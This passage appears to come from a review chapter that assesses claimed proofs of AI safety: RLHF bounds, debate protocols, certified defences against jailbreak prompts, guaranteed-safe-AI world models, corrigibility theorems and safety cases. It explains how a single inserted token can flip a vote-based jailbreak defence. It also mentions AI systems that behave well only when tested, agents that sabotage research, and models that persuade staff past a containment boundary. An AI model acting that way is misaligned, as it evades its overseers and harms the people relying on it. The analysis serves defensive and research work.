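Deep learning researchers had already found problems with bounds that grow with the size of the function class. These uniform convergence bounds limit the error of every function in the class at once. Swamy and colleagues note, citing a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and Kolter, that uniform convergence often fails to predict how deep networks behave. The bounds imply that larger networks need more data, but in practice they often don't.

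Their own reward models are an example. If a bound like RPO's counts every setting of the weights, it grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is about 2.2 times as large for a reward model with 6.9 billion weights as for one with 1.4 billion. Yet the two models were about equally good at picking the best of several summaries. Bounds based on description length, such as the one Gan and colleagues describe, don't depend on the number of weights in this way.

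## Guarantees claimed for debate, jailbreak defences and verified systems

Alignment researchers also promise proofs outside preference training, about debates between AI systems, filters against harmful prompts, whole verified systems, and agents that accept correction. Few of these proofs need the Bradley–Terry model, but each depends on other assumptions.

### Debate before a human judge

Raters can't reliably compare answers they don't understand. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges only a small part of the dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a fixed number of human judgements can be enough, however long the argument is.

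In outline, debater A writes out every step of its reasoning, debater B points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. In a debate about a contract with 400 clauses, for example, a lawyer might read only the one in dispute. Suppose the full reasoning takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory, and people always answer the same question in the same way. Then the honest debater needs time of order $T\log T$, the judge needs time of order $S\log T$, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A further theorem, with a computer-checked proof, covers the case where human answers vary at random.

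The guarantee requires models that can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time. Developers can partly test this by asking experts to check some arguments in full, but they can't test it on arguments too long for any expert to check. The theorem also treats human answers as correct by definition. Repeating a debate reduces the effect of random mistakes, but a consistent bias, like the one Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings of harm, becomes part of the "correct" answer.

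Writing everything out takes a lot of work, so other versions of debate let A split a claim into smaller claims and continue with only one of them. A dishonest debater can then hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose A claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that the number isn't prime, so they know some claim must be false, but B would have to factor the number to find out which.

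*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives B an easier task. B, the estimator, only states a probability that each smaller claim is true. A, the prover, then picks a claim and states whether B's number is too high or too low. A gains the size of B's error if it has the direction right, and loses that amount otherwise. If one claim in ten is false and neither debater knows which, B can give each claim 90%. If A then calls one of these numbers too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero, so A no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

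Under this rule, B can undermine an honest prover's sound argument by lowering many probabilities slightly. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies support a drug. Overturning a quarter of those studies removes the majority, so $\rho=4$. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has $\rho=100$, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure.

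Developers can calculate $\rho$ if they know the claims' true answers and the rule for deriving the conclusion from them. For an informal argument, they can only estimate $\rho$. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. A suitable estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward whether or not the argument is stable.

### What debate training would have to achieve

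The main conclusion, that A answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$, holds only if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium. At that equilibrium, B responds almost optimally to A's strategy, and A's strategy is nearly the best against such responses. This requirement is a version of the exact-optimization assumption in RLHF theory.

One case that favours the theorem has five levels of claims. Each claim depends on three smaller ones, all true, and any two of them would be enough to support it, so $\rho=1.5$. To guarantee 95% accuracy, training must leave neither debater able to gain more than about 0.0009 by changing strategy, on a scale where the last round's reward can approach 1. The theorem's upper bound on the estimator's computation is about 50 billion calls to A, multiplied by the length of the question and an unstated constant. Checking all 243 of the most basic claims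 would take far less computation, so the bound guarantees a reduction only for much larger arguments. A trained estimator might need much less computation than the bound allows.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists by building it step by step, but each step uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using A's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded. A high reward could also mean that B is too weak to resist a dishonest A, so this check works only if B is close to its best response.

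Proofs in this area can also be wrong. An earlier version of the paper had an incorrect main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of its authors later found and fixed the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead uses protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the judge.

### Certificates against harmful prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A certified defence guarantees that its decision stays the same under every change to the text up to a stated size.

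*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presented the first such framework, erase-and-check. A safety filter examines the prompt and many shortened versions of it, and the defence rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence therefore rejects the altered prompt if the filter flags the original, whatever the added text contains. With Llama 2 as the filter, the defence had a certified detection rate of 92% on harmful prompts and correctly labelled 97% of safe ones.

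This guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests, which developers can measure on a sample. It doesn't cover a user who rewords the request. It also requires a lot of computation when the added tokens could be anywhere. For a 40-token prompt with up to five additions, the filter would have to check about 760,000 versions.

SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters and found that attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, without reaching zero. In one fitted curve, the success rate was 9.7% after ten changes and levelled off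 at 4.3%.

They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes, and estimate $\varepsilon$ from data. But their condition applies to each attack separately, while the measured success rate is an average over many attacks. If every attack has an independent 5% chance of succeeding on each copy, a vote over ten copies stops more than 99.99% of attacks. The average is also 5% if one attack in 20 works on every copy and the rest work on none, but voting then stops only 95%. Measuring each attack's success rate separately would distinguish these cases, though only for known kinds of attack.

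Other certificates need no assumption about how attacks break. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse a defence that makes many copies of a prompt, blanks each token with probability $\beta$ and asks a detector about every copy. Let $p$ be the share of copies that the detector calls harmful. An attacker who changes $d$ tokens affects only the copies in which at least one changed token is still visible, so the share after the attack is at least

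$$p-(1-\beta^{d}).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, changing two tokens could lower the share of copies that trigger the detector by 0.99. The certificate therefore works only if the system rejects a prompt when a tiny share of copies triggers the detector. The experiments use a threshold of 0.0046%, at which even a perfect detector's certificate covers at most four changed tokens. In six test configurations, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average certified change to zero. A low threshold can cause false alarms. The team used harmless prompts to choose the threshold, but acknowledges that this doesn't independently estimate the false-alarm rate.

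At the low threshold, the average certificate covered between one and two token substitutions, depending on the model, and no insertions or deletions. The coverage is small partly because changing about three tokens in a typical test prompt can remove its harmful meaning, according to the team's annotation, so a correct certificate couldn't extend much further.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an average certificate of 14.6 tokens against one type of attack. Their defence gives the model copies of the prompt, each keeping a random 70% of the user's tokens, and takes a majority vote. The theorem states that the vote cannot flip if the winning margin exceeds $1-2s$, where $s$ is the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. But the proof gives a threshold of $2(1-s)$. For one changed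 token, $s=0.3$, so the required margin is 0.4 in the theorem and 1.4 in the proof. No margin can exceed 1, so at this setting the proof does not guarantee protection against even one changed token.

A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose a model refuses every copy of the original prompt but complies with any copy that contains one particular token. The original margin is 1, well above 0.4. If an attacker replaces one token in the prompt with that token, 70% of the copies contain it and the vote flips. Even the incorrect formula couldn't certify more than seven changes with the 100,000 samples per prompt that the experiments used.

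Cheng and colleagues also report that the defence reduced one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is evidence that the defence works against that attack, but it is the same kind of evidence as any other test result.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes guarantees for whole systems, which would require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model. The certificate may be a full proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

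They argue first that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times per million miles, and only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations, and a system might behave well only when it detects a test. Bridge building offers a more hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% after engineers developed better theory.

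A proof within a world model doesn't show that the model matches the world. Suppose a verifier limits the probability of a serious accident to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, which would raise that probability to 10%. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the model is incomplete. The specification may also fail to capture harm, which has no agreed mathematical definition. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that a model's predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, since errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also cause unsafe decisions.

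Defenders can reply that testing relies on a similar assumption, often unstated, that deployment will resemble the tests. A written model lets outsiders look for mistakes, and it doesn't have to be exact. If a drone's battery lasts between 20 and 30 minutes, a proof that covers every value from 15 to 35 minutes is valid even if nobody knows the true one. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of caution wherever feasible. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn a simplified world model and measure its error.

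This reply is convincing for known quantities such as battery life, but weaker for mechanisms that nobody thought to include. A very cautious model may also rule out every useful action. The case for guaranteed safe AI is therefore strongest for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers understand well.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced real proofs, but only in limited settings. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), an agent explores small puzzle worlds, works out their rules and writes them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It can then prove that a goal is reachable or impossible, even for sequences of actions it never tried. If a proved prediction fails, the fault must lie in a learned rule, not the reasoning, so the agent explores further. This partly answers the objection about world models, because interaction can test the rules. But the puzzles have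 discrete actions and immediate feedback, and the method has not been tested with hidden information, delayed effects or chance.

*Containment Verification* (2026) avoids most of the world model by verifying only the boundary through which an AI system acts. For instance, a boundary that blocks payments above $100 would work however badly the model behaved, provided every payment went through the boundary. Developers can partly check that condition by isolating the system and reviewing its connections. The guarantee doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation, so the model could still persuade an employee to make a payment that the boundary would block.

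Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proves that a system meets its specification if its parts, and the rules that coordinate them, each meet certain local conditions. Engineers would still have to prove that the actual software and its external effects match the mathematical description. He also notes that a system could satisfy a list of prohibitions by refusing every task, so a specification must include required behaviour too.

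*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed verifier that never approves a violation will fail to certify some acceptable cases once they are complex enough. Like the theorem about inevitable hallucination, this result doesn't establish how often such cases arise in practice. A developer may be able to avoid them by designing a system whose behaviour is simple enough to verify.

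### Agents with provable goals

Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* calls for "provably beneficial" machines. Such a machine would aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. The proof would show that people can expect to be better off with the machine than without it.

The off-switch game, which Russell and colleagues published in 2017, shows why uncertainty could make a machine accept correction. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to an assistant's user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the assistant acts at once, the expected value is 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a user who knows which is true and will stop the action only if it is harmful, the expected value is 6. The assistant therefore has a reason to let the user switch it off.

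This conclusion depends on the user's judgement and the assistant's beliefs. If the user makes the wrong choice more than 40% of the time, acting at once has a higher expected value than waiting. If the assistant is certain that the action is good, it expects to gain nothing by waiting, even when it is wrong. Its initial beliefs must therefore allow for the user's true preferences, a form of realizability. The theory also needs people to have preferences that a machine can represent, and a way to combine those preferences when people disagree.

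Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task, in that order of priority, instead of specifying all of human value. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. One theorem proves exact corrigibility for a single round of an off-switch game in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Another covers longer periods and agents that create other agents. It proves that the probability of a safety violation stays below a limit if each learned score has a small mean squared error and the agent plans almost optimally.

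The second theorem turns a question about goals into one about data. As with reward models, a low average error still allows large errors in rare situations, which the agent may seek out. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk lies in data coverage and evaluation quality.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designs a safety layer that makes an agent accept changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, a force may be strong enough to break this layer, and observing an agent in a friendly setting cannot rule out such a force.

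### Which assumptions more data can test

The table sorts the main assumptions by whether they concern statistics, the specification of what people want, or the world a system operates in. It leaves out near-perfect optimization, which debate training and RLHF also assume.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Concerns | Can developers test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF bounds such as χPO's | The data cover a good policy and the class contains the truth | Statistics | Partly |
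| The same bounds | Votes reflect a true reward | Specification | Partly |
| Debate | People could check each step, and their answers are correct | Specification | Partly |
| Prover–estimator debate | The honest argument is stable | Specification | Yes for explicit rules with known answers, otherwise partly |
| Erase-and-check | The filter recognizes unaltered harmful requests | Statistics | Yes, for similar requests |
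| SmoothLLM | Attacks always fail after $k$ changes | World | Yes, and tests contradict it |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model includes everything relevant | World | Partly |
| Provably beneficial AI | People's choices reveal their preferences | Specification | Partly |
| Nayebi's corrigible agents | The learned safety scores are accurate wherever the agent acts | Statistics | Partly |
| Holtman's safety layer | Nothing in the world is strong enough to break it | World | No |

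RLHF theorems assume little about the world because they cover only how a response is scored as text, not what happens after someone acts on it. That omission is reasonable for a summary of a Reddit post but not for an agent that runs code or sends payments. Proofs about such agents have to describe the consequences of actions, and collecting more preference data doesn't make that description more accurate.

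## How much weight to give a claim of proof

A reader should allow for mistakes in the proof before asking whether a theorem's assumptions hold. Some mistakes are harmless, like the missing factor of two in RPO's proof, but the jailbreak theorem of Cheng and colleagues is false as stated.

### How often published proofs are wrong

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published papers for objective mistakes, such as invalid derivations and miscalculated tables. The papers came from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The checker reported 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in the mathematics. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. The team reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263. The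 checker also missed 40% of the mistakes the team had planted in copies of its own papers.

These figures don't give the probability that a particular theorem is false. Many machine learning papers contain little theory, and one of the "substantive" mistakes was a dataset size overstated a hundredfold. But some mistakes are serious, such as one that invalidates three of the four main theoretical results in an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control. The proof needed coverage, meaning a finite limit on the ratio between another policy's probabilities and those of the policy that produced the data. The data policy chose actions at random from a continuous range, so it had zero probability of choosing the one definite action that the other policy always takes, and no finite limit exists.

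Another example shows that a checker can correct one mistake and miss another. A 2024 paper defined a norm, a measure of size, for matrices by adding up the sizes of the differences between columns. The checker corrected an equals sign in the proof where only an inequality holds, and the human reviewer accepted the correction. But the formula is not a norm unless the paper elsewhere excludes nonzero matrices whose columns are all the same, because it gives them a value of zero and a norm can be zero only for the zero matrix.

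Authors find errors in their own drafts too. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, offered an AI checker to people about to submit papers to two conferences. Among 733 respondents from ICML, a machine learning conference, 35% said it had found significant errors in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 12% of 124 respondents said the same. Fewer than a fifth of the reviewed submissions led to a survey response, and authors with a serious error may have been more likely to reply. Errors are harder to fix after publication because machine learning conferences have no formal way to correct a flawed paper, as *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out.

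### What a proof checker confirms

A formal proof removes most of this doubt. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. The one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days, in the proof language Lean.

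The same tools now cover some of the mathematics behind RLHF bounds. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built a Lean library for statistical learning theory, including the covering numbers that measure the size of a function class. It took about 500 hours of supervised work with an AI agent, and they had to supply assumptions that standard textbooks leave implicit. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports complete Lean versions of 20 papers on optimization. *Beyond the Library* (2026) does the same for the main theorems of seven research papers and identifies a gap in a published STOC proof. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proposes that suitable theorems about machine learning should increasingly come with Lean proofs, and supplies them for its own two main results.

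A claimed proof can be wrong. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three the next day, because a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. The three withdrawals reflect only what people noticed within a day, so three in 722 is not an error rate. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking system that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

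Repeated informal checks are weaker evidence than they seem. The same system found an error in an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found nothing. The rate of catching mistakes in the test by Bianchi and colleagues was 60%. If each round had an independent 60% chance of catching a mistake, all twelve would miss it only about once in 60,000 cases, so AI checkers probably overlook the same things.

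A reader of a Lean proof still has to check which statement it proves. According to a Xena post, about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The post also gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which says that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $a=b=c=0$ makes the statement false.

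Careful experts also make such mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand. In seven of the papers, the theorem as stated was false because an assumption was missing, though nearly all these omissions were trivial. For another 11 papers, an AI audit found mistakes in the team's translations that human reviewers had missed. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that software cannot in general confirm that a formal statement has the intended meaning, so experts have to read it.

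A proof checker also does not test a proof's assumptions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) has a section on "reward learning with provable guarantees", with definitions in Lean. Its definition of a preference dataset does not allow both a vote for answer A over answer B and a vote for B over A. Real raters constantly break this rule, and so do ideal raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If A's reward is higher by 1, ten of their votes on the pair will include at least one for each answer about 96% of the time. The section also links consistent preferences to safe behaviour, but a model can consistently prefer harmful answers.

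### A procedure for discounting

A practitioner can work out what remains of a "provable" claim in seven steps:

1. Restate the title as a conditional that includes every assumption.
2. Identify the comparison policy and the reward.
3. Put your own numbers into the bound.
4. Mark each assumption as testable, partly testable or untestable.
5. Work out what happens if an assumption fails slightly.
6. Compare the algorithm in the proof with the one in the code.
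7. Look for a theorem that points the other way.

The third step alone can be decisive. Li, Yi and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear and prove that training recovers the reward's exact weights if there are enough prompts and the responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Suppose there are 4,096 features and the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1. The variances in all directions then add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4,096. Even with this most favourable value, the theorem needs about 200 trillion prompts. They say that such strict coverage is often missing in practice, and prove a second theorem with a weaker condition.

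For example, suppose a housing charity wants to train an open model with eight billion parameters to answer tenants' questions. It has 30,000 comparisons, each judged by one volunteer. The charity's own reference model wrote the responses in 27,000 of them, and a commercial chatbot wrote the responses in the other 3,000. The charity's engineers know DPO and are considering χPO because of its guarantee against overoptimization.

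The guarantee depends on five assumptions that the slogan leaves out: the votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reference policy wrote the responses, the network can express the best policy under χPO's penalty, rewards stay within a known range, and training finds the exact minimum. If all five hold, there is a 95% probability that the gap to a comparison policy is below a certain number.

The reward in that sentence is whatever makes volunteers prefer an answer. If volunteers can't tell that a cited law is out of date, the reward doesn't penalize outdated law. A housing lawyer would still have to check some of the answers, however good the bound is.

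The engineers can choose a comparison policy they are able to examine, in which the reference model writes 16 answers and the lawyer picks the best. Its coverage coefficient is at most 16. Suppose a single answer is correct for 60% of test questions, and at least one of the 16 is correct for 80%. Suppose also that correct answers have a true reward of 2 and wrong ones 0, so that raters choose the correct answer over a wrong one 88% of the time. The comparison policy then averages 1.6 and the reference model 1.2, so the bound must be below 0.4 to guarantee any improvement over the reference model.

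The engineers can meet the condition on who wrote the responses by dropping the chatbot's 3,000 comparisons, which raises the bound by only 5%. With the remaining 27,000 comparisons, a million candidate policies, $V_{\max}=4$ and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is about 22. They would need about 80 million comparisons to lower it to 0.4.

The χPO theorem has no error term, so it doesn't cover even small failures of its assumptions. The engineers plan to train only a small set of added weights, which makes such a failure more likely, and to stop after one pass through the data, which probably won't reach the exact minimum. A search for opposing theorems also turns up a result that DPO can make a model worse when its policy class is too small. χPO also learns its reward through the policy, so it may share this weakness.

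After these deductions, the theorem gives the charity no useful limit on the model's error. The reasoning behind the theorem still matters if the charity can afford only one training run. In that case χPO is the safer choice, because its stronger penalty makes a badly chosen $\beta$ less damaging, as the summarization experiment showed. If the charity can pay for several runs, the engineers should tune both methods and have people compare the answers on new questions. If one method's true win rate is 55%, about 800 votes on separate questions give an 80% chance of detecting its advantage at the usual 5% significance level. The lawyer's check is still necessary.

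The charity can check some assumptions only after training or once tenants are using the model. In the table, "partly" means "partly testable".

| Assumption | Before training | After training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula | Partly, with repeated votes on triples | Partly, with votes on the new model's responses | Partly, with votes on logged responses |
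| The class contains the truth | Partly, with small trial runs | Partly, by comparing error with rater noise | Partly, by the same comparison on users' prompts |
| The learned reward is bounded | Testable, by clipping | Testable | Testable |
| The true reward is bounded | Partly, from lopsided votes | Partly | Partly |
| The data cover a known policy, such as best-of-16 | Testable | Testable | Testable |
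| The data cover the best possible policy | Untestable | Untestable | Untestable |
| The data cover the trained policy | Untestable, because it doesn't exist yet | Partly, from sampled probability ratios | Partly, from ratios on users' prompts |
| A network's training finds the exact optimum | Untestable | Partly, by looking for a run with lower loss | Partly |
| Users' prompts resemble the training prompts | Untestable | Untestable | Partly, from logs |

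### Five assumptions at 80%

Suppose the engineers are 80% confident in each of five assumptions. If the assumptions are independent, all five hold with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If they aren't independent, the probability could be anything from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the assumptions always hold or fail together, and 0 if exactly one assumption fails in every case, because the five separate 20% risks then add up to 100%.

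In practice, making one assumption more likely to hold can make another less likely. For example, a larger network is more likely to contain the best policy, but training is less likely to find the exact optimum in it. The engineers should therefore estimate how likely each assumption is, given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply those probabilities.

It is also odd to be 80% confident that a reward is exactly linear, or that training reached an exact minimum, because such assumptions are almost certainly false if taken literally. The 80% can only be confidence that they are close enough to true, and a theorem without an error term doesn't define "close enough".

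The 33% is not the probability that the method works. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumptions hold and $q$ the probability that the method works well even if they don't. If the theorem guarantees good results under its assumptions, the total is

$$p+(1-p)\,q.$$

With $p=0.33$ and $q=0.7$, this is 80%, leaving aside the theorem's own 5% chance of failure. If the engineers would otherwise estimate 70% in either case, the theorem adds 10 percentage points. A 10% chance that the proof is wrong would remove only one of those points. But if the bound is vacuous, as it is for the charity, the theorem doesn't guarantee good results even when every assumption holds, and the estimate stays at 70%. In this example, a formal proof would help the charity much less than a smaller bound.

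### Does theory inform practice?

Theory has long produced useful ideas. Zhang, Lee and Liu credit statistical learning theory with informing regularization, which penalizes complicated models, and cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. Developers use both without calculating a bound. Gan and colleagues hope that theory will turn the development of language models from rules of thumb into a principled discipline, though they call present understanding "disproportionately nascent".

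One argument for patience is that forty years passed between Einstein's equation for mass and energy and the atomic bomb, and about 33 years between the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function and ChatGPT. The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the theorem proves that a suitable network exists but doesn't show how to train one, and training was most of the work.

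Sceptics doubt that theory has changed much of what engineers do. Its best-known recent product is a set of rules for adjusting learning rates as networks grow, which engineers could have found by experiment or with rough calculations. Some of the most useful quantitative tools have no proof behind them. For example, Gan and colleagues describe formulas that developers fit to small training runs and then use to predict a large model's error on new mixtures of training data. Developers can find out fairly quickly whether these predictions are right.

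Preference training has evidence for both sides. RPO's theorem justified an existing practice, the use of an imitation term. χPO is a better example for the theorists, because someone tuning DPO by trial and error would have had little reason to try χPO's extra penalty, and the penalty worked as predicted in the summarization experiment. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem was useful in another way, because its conditions gave them a list of possible reasons why online training beats DPO.

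On the other hand, losses derived from the RLHF objective showed no visible advantage over equally tuned methods, and χPO's best result did not beat DPO's by more than the noise. There is therefore a fairly good case for using theory to produce designs and explanations, but a poor one for using its bounds to predict a chat model's error. Much of the dispute comes from citing theory's success in design and explanation as evidence that its bounds are good predictions.

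### Theorems in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for railways, nuclear plants and other hazardous systems, and some AI developers and government researchers now draft them for AI. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A theorem can connect these claims, but each of the theorem's assumptions then becomes another claim that needs evidence.

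Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developer trains the agent through debate. The argument depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in deployment, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate are mainly relevant to the second claim. The other three require evidence about training, monitoring and the consequences of mistakes.

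The chance that a theorem's assumptions are false can easily exceed the failure probability it gives, as in the earlier example of an incomplete world model. Separate tests can reduce this problem. Suppose a theorem limits the probability of a serious failure to 1 in 10,000, and the safety team is 95% confident in its assumptions. Without other evidence, the team can only limit the overall probability to about 5%. If tests show a failure rate of at most 1% even when the assumptions are false, the limit drops to about 6 in 10,000. The tests help this much only if they include the situations in which the assumptions fail, which are often the hardest to think of.

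RLHF bounds are also limited because they apply to average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the comparison policy always gives perfect answers, and a theorem guarantees that the trained model's average reward is at most 0.01 lower. The model could still give an answer with zero reward 1% of the time, or 10,000 times a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. That may be acceptable for a summarizer. But a safety case for an agent that could cause serious damage with a single action would need a limit on how often such actions occur, and a bound on average reward provides a useful limit only if the gap is extremely small.
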